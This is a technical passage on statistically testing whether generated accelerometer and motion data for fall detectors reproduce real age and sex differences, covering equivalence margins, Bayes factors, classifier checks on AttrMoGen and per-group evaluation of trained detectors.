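The choice of margin should depend on how the data will be used. If the clips will train a fall detector, the developer can lower the peaks in the training set by 0.1 g, 0.2 g and so on, retrain the detector each time, and find the smallest change that makes it miss noticeably more falls. The developer can also base a margin on recordings of real falls, for example by taking a fraction of the difference between older and younger people.

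The margin should be in physical units. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations means 0.1 g for a generator whose peaks have a standard deviation of 0.5 g, and 0.2 g for one whose peaks have a standard deviation of 1 g. The noisier generator would be allowed twice the effect for no good reason. A margin based on the ordinary variation of the system has the same weakness. *Relative Bias* (2025), a method for comparing language models, derives its margin from how much a set of baseline models differ from each other, so a badly biased model can pass if the baselines disagree widely.

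Some fields have official conventions for the equivalence margin. Tomek and colleagues mention the rule that two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Huang and Hooker use a margin of 5% of the average price, which they take from a draft Colorado insurance regulation. Nobody has set such a margin for generated sensor data, so testers have to justify their own.

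Young and Matthews show how to do this when the best available figure does not quite fit. Earlier research had found a change of two points on a 0–10 pain scale to be clinically important, and they used half of that, one point, as their margin. Every difference in pain ratings was within it. But the two-point figure came from changes within patients with chronic pain, and they considered it generous for a difference between groups. They therefore also tried tighter margins, which gives readers who reject the original one a result they can still use. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point.

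Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier audit in which language models allocated charitable aid. That audit found an advantage of 0.090 points for Black applicants when models rated them, and a penalty of up to 0.067 positions for applicants from minority groups when models ranked them. In the new audit, the advantage in ratings was 0.047 points, with an upper limit of 0.084, just inside the 0.090 margin. The first estimate for rankings of job applicants was too imprecise, so they collected another 12,000 ranked places, which lowered the limit on any penalty to 0.052 positions. For loans and medical triage, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the results could neither reveal nor rule out a penalty of 0.067.

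A test whose margin is taken from an earlier finding can show that the finding did not recur at its original size, but not that any remaining difference is harmless. An advantage of 0.047 points is still about half the published one, and whether it matters depends on what the ratings are used for.

Critics object that any margin is arbitrary, and that a researcher can choose one wide enough to get the desired answer. Tomek and colleagues accept that researchers will choose different margins, but they do not see this as a flaw, since others can examine and dispute a stated margin. Someone who concludes "no effect" from a non-significant result is also using a margin, without stating it. In the example with 50 pairs, that unstated margin is a drop of 0.29 g, and it would be larger with fewer pairs.

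Fixing the margin before seeing the data only partly prevents a tester from choosing a convenient one, because a tester who knows roughly how noisy the clips are can still pick a margin that is easy to meet. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* recommends asking independent experts or the people affected for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and combining their answers. For fall data, the people asked could be engineers who build detectors and clinicians who treat older patients.

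Another solution is to report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, does this because its more than 11,000 paired trials would make even a trivial effect significant. For an average difference $\bar d$ with standard error $s$, the smallest margin is approximately

$$|\bar d| + 1.645\,s.$$

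It is 0.29 g for the 50 pairs and 0.17 g for the 400. Readers can compare these figures with whatever margin they think appropriate. In 2026 work, Koobs and Koning of Erasmus University Rotterdam developed tests that remain valid when the researcher chooses the margin after seeing the data. They argue that the real mistake was to reduce the problem to a single margin.

### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each effect size was before the data, and update it using the data. Unlike a p-value, the result can be used to calculate the probability that the effect is small. If every effect size was equally plausible beforehand, the 50 pairs give a probability of about 80% that the true difference is within 0.2 g of zero, and the 400 pairs give about 99%. Many people who read a p-value of 0.38 would like to know this probability,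 but it depends on the prior.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In its usual form, one hypothesis says that the effect is exactly zero, and the other spreads its predictions over a range of sizes. If that range is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\tau^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar d^2}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\right).$$

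Halsey cites a convention by which 3 is moderate evidence for no effect and 10 is strong evidence, while values near 1 are inconclusive. For the two sets of pairs, the results are:

| Effects expected under the alternative | 50 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly small ($\tau$ = 0.2 g) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Often large ($\tau$ = 1 g) | 6.0 | 1.1 |

With 50 pairs, the evidence for no effect is either negligible or moderate, depending on which effects the tester expected. A wide prior shifts the result toward no effect because it puts much of its weight on drops of 1 g or more, which the data contradict. The tester therefore has to justify $\tau$ as carefully as a margin. The chosen value should reflect the effects a generator could plausibly produce.

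With 400 pairs and the narrower prior, the Bayes factor is 4 to 1 in favor of an effect, although the equivalence test showed that the effect is less than 0.2 g. The Bayes factor tests whether the difference is exactly zero, but a developer usually cares more about whether it is negligible. The probability that the effect is within the 0.2 g margin is more useful for judging that.

A Bayes factor can measure how strongly a non-significant result supports the absence of an effect. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied greatly, and it was generally stronger in larger studies.

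### What to write

A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can each succeed or fail, which gives four possible outcomes. The examples below use the margin of 0.2 g. When a difference is significant but the equivalence test fails, the tester should check where the interval lies. If all of it is beyond the margin, as in an interval from 0.25 to 0.45 g, the tester can say the effect is too large to ignore. Huang and Hooker use the verdict "fail" only in this case.

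| Significant difference? | Within the margin? | Example of a 90% interval for the drop | What the tester can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.09 to 0.29 g | "We did not detect an effect of 'elderly' on the average peak, but we cannot exclude one large enough to matter." |
| No | Yes | −0.05 to 0.09 g | "Any effect of 'elderly' on the average peak is smaller than 0.2 g, and we cannot tell whether there is one." |
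| Yes | Yes | 0.03 to 0.17 g | "'Elderly' lowers the average peak, but by less than 0.2 g." |
| Yes | No | 0.06 to 0.44 g | "'Elderly' lowers the average peak, and the drop may be large enough to matter." |

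## Comparing generated differences with differences between real people

If a tester finds that "elderly" in the prompt lowers the average peak by 0.3 g, they still need to check whether older people really fall that much more softly. This requires analysing recordings of real people of different ages in the same way as the generated clips.

### How much age and sex show in real recordings

A person's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from movement recorded at the wrist. In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Sensori on recordings from about 91,000 people in the UK and China. Sensori condenses a day of wrist acceleration into 768 numbers. The researchers used UK Biobank participants to fit linear models that predict sex and age from these numbers, then applied the models unchanged to new people in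 four population studies.

The score for sex predictions is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For age, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual age.

| Data used | Study | Sex (AUROC) | Age (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensori | UK Biobank | 0.996 | 0.837 |
| Sensori | China Kadoorie Biobank | 0.969 | 0.765 |
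| Sensori | English Longitudinal Study of Ageing | 0.988 | 0.846 |
| Sensori | NHANES (United States) | 0.976 | 0.677 |
| Mean and standard deviation of acceleration | All four | 0.536 to 0.635 | 0.291 to 0.427 |

An AUROC can be converted into an effect size. If the model's scores for men and women follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

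$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}).$$

This distance is between 2.6 and 3.8 standard deviations with Sensori, but between 0.13 and 0.49 with only the mean and standard deviation of acceleration. A generator could therefore match real men and women on both statistics and still miss most of what distinguishes their movements.

Summaries stored by consumer devices also contain information about age and sex. Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, released data from 11,894 users of iPhones and Apple Watches, including steps, heart rate, sleep and workouts. Their best model for age, which used 495 hand-crafted features, reached a correlation of 0.587, against 0.284 for a linear model based on means and standard deviations. For sex, the two models scored 0.940 and 0.876 on the area under the precision–recall curve. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 79% of the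 participants in this task were men, so guessing would score about 0.79. Heart rate, which a generator of accelerometer readings does not produce, may also have helped the models.

Differences in daily habits are much less clear-cut. Wang, McGagh and colleagues also tried the reverse, predicting measures of physical activity, steps and sleep from a person's age, sex and body mass index. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.48, so the three traits together explained at most 23% of the variation in any measure. Step counts also differed by country. The median participant took 10,105 steps a day in the Chinese study and 7,938 in the UK Biobank, so data from one country may be a poor reference for a product sold in the other.

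These studies make it plausible that a realistic generator would produce some differences between groups, but they don't show that a three-second fall reveals the faller's age or sex. A full day of data includes when people sleep, what work they do and how much they walk. Sensori's data also contain little information about impacts, because its developers cut off all readings beyond 3 g and filtered out frequencies above 5 Hz. Measuring the size of the difference in falls therefore requires recordings of falls.

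### Testing the gap between two differences

Let $\Delta_{\text{real}}$ be the average peak of older people minus that of younger people in real recordings, and $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ the same difference between "elderly" and "young" clips. The tester wants to know the gap between them:

$$G = \Delta_{\text{gen}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}, \qquad s_G = \sqrt{s_{\text{gen}}^2 + s_{\text{real}}^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard error of each quantity. The formula for $s_G$ assumes that the real and generated data are independent.

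In an invented example, 20 younger and 20 older people each perform a fall. The older people's peak acceleration is 0.30 g lower on average. Peaks vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 g, so the standard error of the difference is 0.16 g. The generator's "elderly" clips peak 0.10 g lower than its "young" ones, with a standard error of 0.04 g.

Comparing the p-values would be misleading here, as it is with two generators. The real difference is not significant (p = 0.06) and the generated one is (p = 0.01), yet the real difference is three times as large. The gap between the two differences is 0.20 g, with a standard error of 0.16 g and a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.5 g, so the generator may understate the effect of age by about 0.5 g or slightly overstate it.

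Generating more clips would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 people. Even with unlimited clips, the tester would need about 98 people per group to detect a gap of 0.2 g with 80% power. Falls by the same person resemble each other, so the unit of analysis in the real data is the person. In the generated data, it is still the template.

The real and generated recordings also have to match in sensor position, sampling rate, filter and mix of activities. If motion-capture recordings of real people are available, the tester can run the recorded skeletons through the same sensor simulator as the generated ones, so that any distortion from the simulator affects both.

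A generator that makes every impact too soft can get the relative effect of age right but still understate the difference between age groups. Suppose real peaks average 3.0 g for younger people and 2.4 g for older people, while generated peaks average 2.0 g and 1.6 g. The difference is 0.6 g in the real data and 0.4 g in the generated data, but the older group's average is 20% lower in both. Comparing ratios as well as differences separates errors in overall force from errors in the effect of age, but the tester should decide beforehand which comparison is the main result.

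### Missing, invented, exaggerated or reproduced

The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers for the drop in average peak from younger to older people. The average peak for younger people's falls is 3.0 g in every case.

| Result | Real drop | Generated drop | Likely effect on a fall detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.3 g | 0 g | The "elderly" clips only add more young people's falls |
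| Invented | 0 g | 0.3 g | The detector learns from soft falls that are not typical of older people |
| Exaggerated | 0.3 g | 1.3 g | The detector learns to treat weak impacts as falls |
| Reproduced | 0.3 g | 0.28 g | The clips are realistic in this respect |

Exaggerating a difference can be worse than missing it. In the table, the exaggerated "elderly" falls peak at 1.7 g. Aderinola and colleagues use a scale on which peaks below 1.8 g are typical of normal walking and peaks above 2.5 g suggest a hard impact or a fall. A detector trained to recognise falls at 1.7 g may therefore raise false alarms when its owner walks normally.

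An invented difference can simply be bad output and need not look like a stereotype. Wang and colleagues, who developed AttrMoGen, added age and gender to the prompts of three models besides MoMask, all three trained without these details. Each produced less realistic motion, with the FID rising from 0.279 to 1.327 for T2M-GPT, from 1.581 to 4.320 for MDM and from 0.349 to 12.727 for MLD. The added details were true of the people who had performed the real motions, so a model that used them correctly should have come closer to those motions.

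Alamgeer and colleagues also tested T2M-GPT and found no demographic effect. The two versions were trained on different data and given different prompts. Still, if a model's FID more than quadruples when the prompt mentions age and gender, those words clearly affect its output.

To claim that a generator reproduces a difference, the tester needs an equivalence test on the gap $G$, with a margin fixed in advance. The spread within each group must match as well as the average. If real older people's peaks have a standard deviation of 0.5 g and the "elderly" clips have one of 0.1 g, the generator has produced nearly the same typical older person each time. The clips leave out the frailest and the fittest people, and a detector may fail on either.

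### Who performed the falls

Most public fall datasets cannot provide $\Delta_{\text{real}}$ for age, and some cannot provide it for sex either:

| Dataset | Kind of fall | Who fell |
|---|---|---|
| KFall | Staged | Young men only |
| SmartFallMM | Staged | Young people only |
| SisFall | Staged | 23 young adults and one 60-year-old |
| FARSEEING | Real | 92 people with a mean age of 76 |

SisFall is less useful than its age range suggests. Fifteen of its 38 participants were 60 or older, but 14 of them performed only everyday activities. The one who also fell was 60, so the dataset contains no falls by anyone in their seventies or eighties.

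Comparing old people's accidental falls in FARSEEING with young people's staged falls in KFall would not solve the problem, because it would mix the effect of age with that of falling on purpose. Video research suggests that falling on purpose has a large effect. Schneider and colleagues trained the same video model separately on seven staged datasets and tested each version on real accidents. The version trained on Le2i had an F1 score of 100% on new staged falls and 58.8% on accidents. For the version trained on UP-Fall, the score dropped from 72.9% to 16.9%.

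A tester can still compare ages within FARSEEING. Aderinola and colleagues used its 150 falls recorded at the lower back at 100 readings a second, which came from 54 people. If the tester splits these people into older and younger halves, and their average peaks have a standard deviation of 0.5 g, the 95% interval for the difference between the halves extends about 0.27 g on either side. The comparison could then show that a generator grossly exaggerates the effect of age, but it could not confirm that a generated drop of 0.3 g is right. It would also be limited because most people in the younger half would still be old.

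Everyday movements are a better starting point than falls. SisFall includes recordings of both young and older people walking and sitting down, made with the same device, so a tester can check whether "elderly" changes a generated walk in the right direction and by the right amount. A generator that fails on walking is unlikely to be right about falls, but one that passes might still get falls wrong, because catching oneself depends on strength and reaction time, which ordinary walking hardly tests.

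### A classifier trained on real motion

When there is no agreed list of features to compare, researchers can train a classifier to tell the groups apart using real people's motion, then apply it to the generated motion. Wang and colleagues did this with HumanAttr, a dataset they assembled from nine earlier collections. It contains 18,199 motions by 640 people aged 5 to 88, about 36 hours in total, and includes each performer's age and gender.

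The classifier was trained on real motions from HumanAttr. AttrMoGen then generated new motions from the dataset's text descriptions under two conditions. In the "true" condition, it received the age and gender of the person who had performed the action. In the "shuffled" condition, it received a randomly assigned age and gender. The score is the share of motions for which the classifier's prediction matched the assigned label. MoMask, the comparison model, has no input for age or gender and received only the text.

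| Group | True: MoMask | True: AttrMoGen | Shuffled: MoMask | Shuffled: AttrMoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.747 | 0.992 | 0.614 | 0.992 |
| Female | 0.546 | 0.985 | 0.383 | 0.983 |
| **Gender, average** | 0.657 | 0.989 | 0.515 | 0.988 |
| Age 5–18 | 0.314 | 0.422 | 0.098 | 0.148 |
| Age 19–35 | 0.694 | 0.728 | 0.621 | 0.661 |
| Age 36–59 | 0.409 | 0.439 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Age 60–88 | 0.556 | 0.787 | 0.162 | 0.387 |
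| **Age, average** | 0.619 | 0.691 | 0.460 | 0.527 |

MoMask's shuffled scores are the baseline for chance. MoMask generates each motion without access to the label it will get, so these scores measure only how often the classifier assigns MoMask's motions to each group. The classifier assigns 61% of them to men and 62% to people aged 19 to 35.

MoMask's scores are higher in the true condition, although it still isn't given the performer's attributes. The text must contain clues to them, because different collections recorded different activities with people of different ages, and a description of the activity therefore indicates who probably performed it. This raises every model's scores in the true condition, so the shuffled scores are a better measure of whether AttrMoGen follows its settings.

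By that measure, AttrMoGen follows the requested gender almost perfectly, scoring 0.988 against a baseline of 0.515. It follows age much less closely, with an average of 0.527 against a baseline of 0.460. When the user requests someone aged 60 to 88, the classifier assigns 39% of the motions to that group, compared with 16% by chance. Requesting someone aged 36 to 59 has no visible effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that AttrMoGen's motions match the attributes the user specifies, but the table supports this only partly for age.

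Near-perfect scores for gender may mean that the generator exaggerates gender differences. If the classifier recognised 85% of real women as women and 98% of generated ones, the generator would be making women's movements more typically female than they are. The paper does not report the classifier's accuracy on real motions outside its training data, so readers cannot tell whether AttrMoGen reproduces the difference or exaggerates it.

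The classifier may also have learned to recognise the recording equipment. Only three of the nine collections include anyone over 55. All three had jitter from the Kinect camera system, which Wang and colleagues reduced by discarding the worst motions and smoothing the rest. Most of the younger people come from collections that did not need this treatment. The classifier could therefore do well on the oldest group by detecting smoothed motion, and AttrMoGen could get its output classified as that group by smoothing it. To rule this out, the tester could train and test the classifier within a single collection, such as ETRI-Activity3D, which contains recordings of 100 people aged 21 to 88.

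The same paper also compares generated and real motions within each age group. AttrMoGen is closer to real motion than MoMask for ages 60 to 88 (an FID of 0.097 against 0.145) and ages 36 to 59 (0.669 against 1.944). MoMask is slightly closer for the youngest group (0.736 against 0.778). Giving the model the performer's real age and gender therefore seems to bring its output closer to that group's real motion in most cases. However, the data are skeletons performing mostly everyday actions, not sensor readings of falls.

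### Whether a generator should reproduce the difference

One argument for ignoring demographics is that group averages are a poor guide to individuals. Age, sex and body mass index explain at most 23% of the variation in the activity measures above, and "elderly" covers both a marathon runner of 66 and someone of 90 who cannot stand unaided. A generator that gives everyone described as "elderly" the same way of moving will be wrong about many of them.

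Privacy can also be a reason not to reproduce a real difference. A company may want to share generated recordings instead of its customers' real ones. If a day of wrist movement identifies a person's sex almost perfectly, a generator that reproduces every difference also gives recipients a way to infer it. For this use, removing the difference is an advantage as long as the data remain useful.

The case for reproducing differences is that a device designed as if everyone's signal were the same can fail people who differ from the average. Yfantidou and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers had tested them on mostly white populations, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the devices' errors delayed the recognition of low oxygen in Black and Hispanic patients.

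The case for reproducing differences is stronger for a fall detector aimed at older people, because nobody is worse off when the training data reflect how older people move. The same reasoning applies to sex only if recordings of men and women differ in a way that affects detection. If they don't, ignoring "man" and "woman" in the prompt is correct behavior for a generator.

Reproducing real differences between groups matters most when a company uses generated clips to check its product for unequal performance. If the word "elderly" has no effect on the generator's output, the "elderly" and "young" clips will be equivalent, and even a detector that misses most older people's falls will appear to work equally well for both groups.

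A developer can avoid part of the dispute by describing the movement instead of the person, for example "walks slowly with short steps, trips and lands on one hip". This gives variety without relying on the model's assumptions about old people. Real recordings can also be grouped by movement. Wang, McGagh and colleagues used a linear model on Sensori's numbers to identify people who had difficulty walking 100 yards, with an AUROC of 0.885. The developer still has to know how common each way of moving is among future users, which again requires data on real people.

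### Testing the trained detector

To find out whether generated clips help or harm a product, the tester trains the detector with and without them and compares its errors on real people in each group.

Three versions are better than two. The first learns from real recordings only, the second also gets generated falls of "a person", and the third gets the same number of falls of "an elderly person" instead. Comparing the second with the first shows what extra clips contribute. Comparing the third with the second shows what the word "elderly" contributes. In an invented example, the results might be:

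| Training data | Falls missed, under 75 | Falls missed, 75 and over | False alarms per week, under 75 | False alarms per week, 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 20% | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Real + "a person" | 16% | 33% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Real + "an elderly person" | 16% | 25% | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Here, including the word in the prompt helps the detector catch another 8 in 100 falls among the oldest users, but it more than doubles their false alarms. The generated falls may be so soft that the detector confuses sitting down heavily with falling. Someone who gets three false alarms a week may stop wearing the device, and then none of their falls will be detected. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more falls, so a fair comparison sets each version's threshold to give the same overall rate of false alarms.

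Aderinola and colleagues show how to count errors realistically. Their detector classifies three-second windows of a continuous recording, with a new window starting every second. They count a fall as detected if an alarm overlaps a short period around the impact, and they count repeated alarms for the same event once. No person appears in both the training and the test data. How far performance dropped on real falls depended on the type of detector, so a tester should try more than one type before attributing a good or bad result to the generated clips.

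There are too few recordings of real falls to compare groups precisely. If a detector misses 20% of 75 falls by men and 30% of 75 falls by women, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 24 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would take about 290 falls per group, and more if some people fell several times. Comparing two detectors on the same falls is more precise, because the tester can see which falls only one of them caught.

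Measuring how often a detector gives false alarms requires long recordings of ordinary life. Each FARSEEING recording lasts 20 minutes, so 150 of them total 50 hours. A detector with one false alarm a day would produce only about two in that time. For a wrist-worn detector, longer recordings could come from population studies such as the UK Biobank, which recorded tens of thousands of men and women for up to a week each. Falls are so rare that nearly every alarm in such data would be false.

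Published tests have not yet made this comparison. Alamgeer and colleagues added generated falls to four real datasets, including SisFall and KFall, and trained a neural network on each combination. The generated falls helped most with data recorded at about 20 readings a second and gave unstable results at 200. They did not split the results by age or gender. SisFall and KFall have almost no falls by older people, so splitting by age would hardly have been possible with those two datasets.

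Unlike these datasets, OmniFall, the video dataset by Schneider and colleagues, is balanced. It contains 2,000 generated videos for each of six age groups, from toddlers to people over 65, and each group has 200 videos of each of ten activities. Measured by the distance between video features, the generated videos were also closer to genuine accidents than any of the staged datasets were, partly because the generated and accident videos both include many outdoor scenes.

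Adding these videos to the staged ones improved the detection of genuine accidents, with F1 rising from 61.2% to 65.6%. But the share of falls that the model caught dropped from 77.6% to 72.9%. The number of false detections follows from the definition

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of falls detected, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false detections. For every 100 real falls, the model trained on staged videos missed 22 and made about 76 false detections. With the generated videos, it missed 27 and made about 49. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed fall is than a false alarm, which F1 does not take into account.

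Schneider and colleagues believe their generated videos improve fall detection for all demographic groups, but they did not break down their results on genuine accidents by age or gender, so those results cannot show this. A breakdown can reveal problems that an average hides. When Schuetz and colleagues tested methods for filling in missing data from wearables, they reported separate scores for women, men, people under 40 and people aged 40 and over. Women had the lowest score for 14 of the 15 methods.

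OmniFall includes one test across age groups. Schneider and colleagues trained a detector on generated young and middle-aged adults and tested it on generated toddlers, children and elderly people. It missed markedly more falls in these groups. The generated people therefore differ enough by age to affect a detector, although settings and clothing also varied with age and may account for part of the drop. To find out whether a detector trained on real young adults would also miss more falls in other age groups, researchers would need videos of real falls by toddlers and older people.
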